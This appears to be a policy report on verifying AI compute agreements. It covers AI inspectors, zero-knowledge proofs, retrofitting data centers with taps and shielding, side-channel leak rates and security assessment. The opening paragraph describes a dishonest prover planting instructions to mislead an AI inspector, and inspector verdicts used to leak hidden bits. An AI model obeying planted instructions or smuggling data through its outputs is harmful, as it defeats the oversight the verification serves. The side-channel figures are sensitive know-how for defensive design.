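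Some checks require judgment, such as deciding whether an answer helped someone with a forbidden use, and an AI model might have to do them. A dishonest prover could plant instructions in its records to mislead this AI inspector. To limit what the inspector can leak, one system that Cankaya cites lets it return only true, false, unsure or error, so each verdict holds at most two bits. But 3,200 verdicts could still carry 6,400 bits, enough for 25 cryptographic keys. The evaluation environment should therefore release one overall result, not a list of verdicts.

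### Other ways to check the records

The gateway builds on the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues, which also commit to a cluster's traffic. Harack and colleagues think some agreements could be verified with existing hardware, but others would need major investment in developing and installing verification infrastructure. The gateway would need that kind of investment, even though most of its parts are already on sale.

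Zero-knowledge proofs could make the evaluation environment unnecessary. The prover would run the check itself and produce a mathematical proof that the declared model turned a particular request into a particular answer. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or the text, so none of its computers would handle the prover's secrets. The verifier would still need the taps, because the proof has to refer to traffic that actually left the building.

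The amount of computation needed for the proofs may already be acceptable. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a research system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 3,200 proofs would occupy 30 GPUs for a day. In the zkLLM experiments, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that continued, a model 100 times as large would need 300 GPUs for a day, or 1.5% of the example data center.

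Accuracy is a harder problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions in ways that depend on the hardware and software. The proven answer may therefore differ slightly from the chip's, and the verifier would again have to tolerate deviations that could hide a message. Cankaya considers reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof an open problem. Systems like zkLLM also reveal the model's architecture, which may be a trade secret.

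For these reasons, zero-knowledge proofs are only the backup plan in Cankaya's design. A prover whose main concern is theft should still want them, because they would keep the verifier's programmable computers away from the prover's weights.

### What exists so far

The complete gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. In the designers' worst case, 100,000 GPUs would send out 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialized hardware to reach that speed, and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

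Some of the components have worked separately. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch. The German stock exchange used 60 devices to tap and record trading traffic in Frankfurt, and about 100 US service providers use one company's tapping equipment for lawful interception. These precedents show that taps can handle busy networks. But earlier wardens were designed for a single owner who trusted the device, and the history of lawful interception does not suggest that taps are safe from intruders.

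RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines similar parts to protect model weights and data, without a verifier. The design divides a facility into strictly separate sections, linked by data diodes and formally verified protocols. RAND thinks it could be built today with proven technology, and recommends detailed design and prototyping. Limited connections and fixed software would make such a facility unsuitable for most commercial work, but should also make it easier to verify, since there would be fewer outgoing connections to monitor and fewer software changes to check. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a related study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure more generally.

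Two companies are moving from designs on paper to hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project with 16 H100 GPUs at a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the system. The institute's red team plans attacks to find its weaknesses and does not show Lucid the plan in advance. The attacks will include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

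The project won't test the gateway itself. Lucid Computing's system relies on attestation, signed power readings and a programmable network card, and commits to measurements of the traffic rather than to its contents. The attestation especially needs an independent test, because researchers have defeated attestation cheaply in the laboratory. Another goal is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. In the example data center, a 10% error could hide the work of 2,000 chips, 100 times the 0.1% in the sampling example.

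Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that the system won't be good enough for a treaty. It also cites an assessment by Amodo's engineers that red-teaming of recomputation had not started and that work on securing the recomputation servers was not on track. Those servers would handle the weights and customer data in an evaluation environment. A useful early test would have a red team act as a dishonest verifier and measure how many bits it could extract.

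## Retrofitting existing data centers

Lucid Computing can arrange its 16 GPUs around the verification equipment, but an agreement reached in the next few years would have to cover large data centers that were not designed for verification. Installing the equipment in a running facility almost certainly weakens security during the work, because outsiders and their devices come close to machines that hold model weights. The effect afterwards depends mainly on how secure the facility was before. A commercial site with ordinary locks and patchy records could end up safer, since the verifier would want cameras, access logs and a record of every cable. A site at the top of RAND's security scale would already have these protections, so it would gain little and still have to admit new devices and visitors.

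### Three routes

The parties could update the software or firmware on the installed chips, put external equipment around them, or gradually replace them with chips designed for verification. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares versions of all three for flexHEG, a proposed system that would let AI developers prove claims about how they use their chips.

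| Route | Time needed | Cost | New trust required | Exposure during installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to installed chips | Soon for software, perhaps 2–4 years for firmware | Mostly engineering work and restarts | The chip designer, which signs the firmware | A faulty or malicious update could reach every chip |
| External equipment | Cankaya aims for weeks or months; Petrie and Aarne expect 2–4 years | Cankaya aims for under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Device makers, installers and inspectors | Open racks and foreign devices beside working servers |
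| New chips or buildings | 3.7–7.9 years for chips | An extra 1–2% may be acceptable normally, and 20% with strong political support | A guarantee processor, its enclosure and whoever can change its rules | Low on site, because new chips hold no secrets yet |

The estimates of 2–4 years assume integration is easy. If it is not, owners would have to wait for new chips. The percentages for new chips are a rough guess at what developers would accept, and the actual price could be higher.

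Updating software or firmware is the least disruptive way to retrofit a data center. Software on a server's main processor would be the quickest option, but it relies on trusted execution environments that the server's owner can defeat. Firmware is harder to replace because the chip should accept only code that its manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processors, some of which run a controller with full access to the GPU, including its memory. Verification code running there would have all the access it needs, but anyone who corrupted that code would gain the same access. The owner already depends on the chip designer for updates, but under an agreement the owner might no longer be free to refuse an update it distrusts.

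External equipment can be simpler because its designers can put security ahead of speed. Baker and colleagues expect that small margins of error may require one device per chip, or 20,000 in the example data center. If each rack holds 72 chips, one device per rack would require only about 278 devices, but the verifier would have to accept a larger margin of error.

For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favor modifying or replacing the network interface controller, the component that handles traffic between servers and can read GPU memory directly. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers, so such a device can make a server safer. But as of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. Nvidia might have to loosen this restriction for a verification device, and the owner would then lose an existing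 protection. A tap on a cable outside the server wouldn't require this change, but it would reveal less about the work the server is doing.

### Guarantee processors and new buildings

A guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors AI chips, checks their work against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The data stays on site. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chips from tampering. The enclosure only needs to show whether someone has opened it to verify past work, but to guarantee future compliance it would also have to disable the chips when someone breaks in, which creates the risk of sabotage described earlier.

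In return, the owner could get better encryption. In one version of the design, everything that leaves the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor, which controls the encryption between chips. A thief who tapped the cables connecting the chips couldn't read the weights. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an Nvidia H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

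One estimate is that it would take 1–4 years to add the feature to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7–3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier AI. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 5.5–8 years in total.

Rival states would also have to agree on whose processor to use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest vetting an existing design, developing a new one together, or installing two processors, one from each bloc. With two processors, the device could lock whenever their outputs differed. This design might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, and it would give each bloc a veto over the other's chips, as shared licensing can. A third processor would remove the veto only if both blocs trusted its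 maker.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They don't think this would work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

New data centers are easier to check for hidden rooms because inspectors can look behind the walls during construction, before any model weights arrive. Baker and colleagues suggest such inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses to help check the design of nuclear facilities. In an existing data center, inspectors would have to look behind the walls while the servers were running.

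### Shielding the racks

Taps on the cables prove little if data can leave another way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how a prover might get data past the taps, and proposes defenses that could fit around existing racks. The study comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya developed his system. It is based on three weeks of desk research and recommends that the parties build and attack a prototype before they trust the design.

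| Path out of the racks | Data rate, from experiments unless marked | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second at close range, 100 through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming, antennas |
| Power cables | 1 kilobit per second with software alone, several megabits with hidden hardware | Filters, added noise |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 meters | Metal sheets, sensors, searches for transmitters |
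| Ultrasound in steel | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm | Air between racks, vibration-absorbing supports |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimate) | Grounding, a gap where the water falls through air |
| Hidden signals in optical fiber | Megabits per second (estimate) | Converting the light to electrical signals and back |
| Low-frequency magnetic fields | 5 to 40 bits per second, even through shielding | None, because the rate is so low |

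The proposed setup surrounds eight racks with sheet metal. Cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Inside, a jammer drowns out hidden transmitters, and an antenna monitors for their signals. The antenna can take readings while the jammer pauses, or it can subtract the noise if the verifier has supplied the jamming signal. Inspectors look for hardware that doesn't belong in a server, such as ultrasonic transmitters. A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

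MIRI estimates that the parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The example data center would have about 35 units, for a total of $1.2 million to $5.3 million. These estimates assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide. The power filters are probably among the most expensive parts, but they are hard to price because manufacturers now build most of them by hand to order. For clusters that train models, the equipment for converting optical signals could by itself cost several percent of the price of the servers.

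Guards and inspections cost extra. At $4 million a rack, taking ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware, more than seven times the highest estimate for the parts. If a tenth of the racks contained a hidden device, a random sample of ten would include at least one of those racks about 65% of the time.

### Holding a leak to one kilobit per second

The calculations depend on a formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

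*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *SNR*)

*C* is the most data a channel can carry, in bits per second. *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *SNR* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If signal and noise are equally strong, *SNR* is 1 and the logarithm is also 1, so a band of 1 gigahertz can carry a gigabit per second.

Limiting that band to 1 kilobit per second requires the logarithm to be one millionth. *SNR* is then about 0.0000007, so the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. This is about −62 decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

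Shielding weakens a hidden transmitter's signal, and jamming raises the noise around it. Suppose the signal would otherwise equal the background noise at the receiver. An enclosure that weakened the signal by 40 decibels and a jammer that raised the noise by 22 decibels would together reach the limit. A transmitter with 100 times the power would require another 20 decibels, so inspectors have to make sure nobody can hide a powerful one.

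Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by about 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies. But AI racks need large openings for air and power, so a cheap enclosure around them would weaken signals less, and MIRI relies on jamming to make up the difference. Leaks through power cables are harder to block because a filter has to let the electricity through. If a filter leaves a band of 10 kilohertz open and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second, so a unit with 64 cables could leak 640 kilobits per second. MIRI expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, but nobody has yet shown this in a data center.

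### A limit that protects the treaty but not the owner

MIRI argues that the verifier can tolerate a few kilobits per second because ordinary training across separate units needs far more bandwidth. At 5 kilobits per second, it would take about three and a half years to leak a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. Small secrets would leak much faster, as with the slow reporting links discussed earlier. A 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second, and a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 48 seconds.

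Even the weights are less safe than this suggests if the limit applies to each unit separately. If all 35 units leaked at 5 kilobits per second and a thief could collect all the signals from outside the building, they would have the whole model in 37 days. Shielding the whole building would help prevent this. The verifier also couldn't rely on the limit to stop a few people from secretly using a forbidden model already on the chips, because at about 17 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second is enough for nearly 300 tokens per second.

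The magnetic signals that the proposed setup ignores also matter more to the owner. At 40 bits per second, they would leak a key in about six seconds. A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also get the data it protects, so the owner should change keys often and keep encrypted copies of the weights away from the verifier's equipment.

The defenses could create new leaks. An antenna inside the enclosure is well placed to pick up the emissions that the metal is meant to contain. Cankaya would let such sensors send the verifier only an alarm, but the owner has to be sure that they do nothing else. MIRI suggests keeping some of the sensors' capabilities secret, so that a cheating prover can't know what will go unnoticed. This conflicts with Baker and colleagues' advice that the owner see the full design of every device. An owner worried about theft should refuse secret capabilities, even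 though this makes cheating a little easier.

Jamming raises a similar problem. The prover must not be able to predict the noise, or it could subtract the noise and recover a hidden signal. But if the owner can't predict the noise, the owner can't easily tell whether the jammer is also sending out stolen data. The verifier could reveal afterwards how it generated the noise, but a cheating prover that had recorded everything could then subtract the noise. The owner is safer if it controls the outer enclosure and measures what gets through.

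### A retrofit from survey to removal

Suppose the two states agree to put taps, sensors and enclosures into the example data center. The verifier first has to know every way in and out of the building, so it asks for floor plans, cable maps and the routes of power and cooling lines, all of which would help a saboteur. The owner could disclose less by doing the survey itself and letting escorted inspectors check a few places at random. During the survey, the owner may also find forgotten cables and unlisted devices that were already a risk.

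Installing foreign equipment adds companies the owner didn't choose to its supply chain. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that are the same for both sides. The owner would oversee manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Most of this has to happen before delivery, so a rushed agreement would probably leave out some of it. A facility that sets up a laboratory for these checks can also use it to inspect its own servers and spare parts, which may never have been checked this closely.

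Recabling is probably the most dangerous stage. Technicians disconnect links and open racks, and a misplaced cable or an extra device is easy to overlook among thousands of legitimate changes. Cankaya still lists how to install taps securely and how to power them as open questions. Each device's power cable would also need a filter.

The owner can reduce the danger by moving each unit's weights elsewhere and overwriting its memory with random data before anyone touches the unit. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of racks and hours for its drives. If the work then took three days per unit, all 35 units would take 105 days, with about 3% of the chips offline at any time. A chatbot could keep running, but a training run that used the whole cluster would have to shrink or stop. Afterward, the data center should have fewer exits, and the owner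 will know where they are.

Metal enclosures have a clearer benefit because they would help stop attackers, including the verifier, from measuring the hardware's emissions. IAPS judged that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. However, enclosures also block cameras and restrict airflow, and a badly fitted one could overheat the chips. The owner should therefore test one unit under full load before building the rest.

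Inspectors are most useful when they arrive unannounced, because a cheating prover has no time to hide anything. But an honest owner also has no time to clear its screens or move sensitive work, and it needs escorts on duty around the clock. MIRI also mentions multinational guards, so some outsiders would be on site permanently. Cankaya wants a continuous record of who enters and which devices they touch, which would also help the owner by discouraging theft by its staff. The owner could keep the record on site and give the verifier only its hash.

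Frequent repairs make it hard to keep enclosures sealed. At the failure rate mentioned earlier for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, an eight-rack unit with 576 GPUs would have a failure about every three and a half days. If technicians opened the enclosure each time, the verifier would have to check the seals on each of 35 units twice a week. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the enclosure can stay closed. About 4% extra would cover three months of failures if the network can route around the broken chips.

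Faulty parts may also have to leave the building. MIRI argues that inspectors who took hardware away would have practically unlimited time to find hidden devices. They could also use that time to recover leftover data and study the owner's designs. The owner should therefore remove all storage first, or insist that the examination take place on site.

If the owner can update the verification equipment alone, it can also disable it. If the verifier must approve each update, the owner has to wait, and it may have to tell a rival about a security flaw before it can fix it. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's hardware security features, or about one a week. But requiring approval from several parties prevents an attacker with one stolen signing key from pushing a malicious update to every device. Fixed-function taps need no updates,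 but a tap with a flaw has to be replaced.

The agreement may end suddenly, perhaps in a crisis, and the verification equipment will contain traces of the owner's data and possibly the verifier's secrets. The parties should agree at the start to destroy this equipment on site with both sides present. Firmware may be harder to remove because many chips block downgrades, so the manufacturer would have to sign a new version without the verification functions. The owner can keep the shielding and the better records, but the verifier will still know the facility's floor plan.

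### Showing that security has not fallen

Cankaya says the verification system "should not lower the security standard of the monitored facility" and wants the system itself to be at least as secure as the data center. Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee the first. If attackers have a 2% chance of breaching the facility each year and equally secure new equipment adds a separate 2% chance, the total rises to almost 4%. To meet the first condition, the equipment has to remove at least as much risk as it adds. If better logs and shielding reduced the original risk to 1.5% and the new devices added 0.4%, the total would be about 1.9%, slightly below the original 2%.

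Nobody can measure such percentages directly. An assessor could instead check whether the facility meets the same security standard before and after the retrofit. But this is hard without an established standard for AI data centers, a gap that IAPS also points out. If the security levels are broad, a facility could also lose a good deal of protection without dropping to the level below.

Attack exercises would be more realistic. The same team, with the same time and budget, could try to steal a dummy model before and after the retrofit. A theft through the new equipment would mean the facility had failed the test. The absence of one would prove much less, because telling a 10% success rate from a 15% one by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 700 attempts before the retrofit and as many after it.

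The most practical way to test whether a retrofit has weakened security is probably to list everything it changes. For each new device, the owner would record what it can read, whether it can write to memory, how much data it can send out and who can update it. The list would also include every existing protection that had to be loosened, such as a block on direct access to GPU memory. The owner would then compare the number of people with access, the number of points where data can leave and the total outgoing bandwidth with the figures from the survey. If nothing on the list got worse and test attacks on a trial unit revealed no new route, the owner would have good reason to believe that security hadn't fallen. If some items improved and others got worse, someone would have to judge whether the gains, such as a better lock, justified the added risks, such as an extra foreign device.

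Read strictly, the requirement also applies during installation, when probably only an emptied unit could meet it. The assessment also depends on which attackers the assessor considers. Shielding and access logs may protect the owner better against criminals and its own staff, while the verifier gains new opportunities to attack. A single overall rating could hide this, so the assessor should test security against the verifier separately.

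Because the requirement protects the owner, it is the owner who must be convinced that the equipment meets it. The owner can run most of these tests without revealing its weaknesses to the verifier. But an owner that wants to avoid verification could claim that every device fails. A neutral assessor could settle the dispute by testing the equipment in a replica of one unit, which would reveal less about the real building's defenses than testing inside that building.
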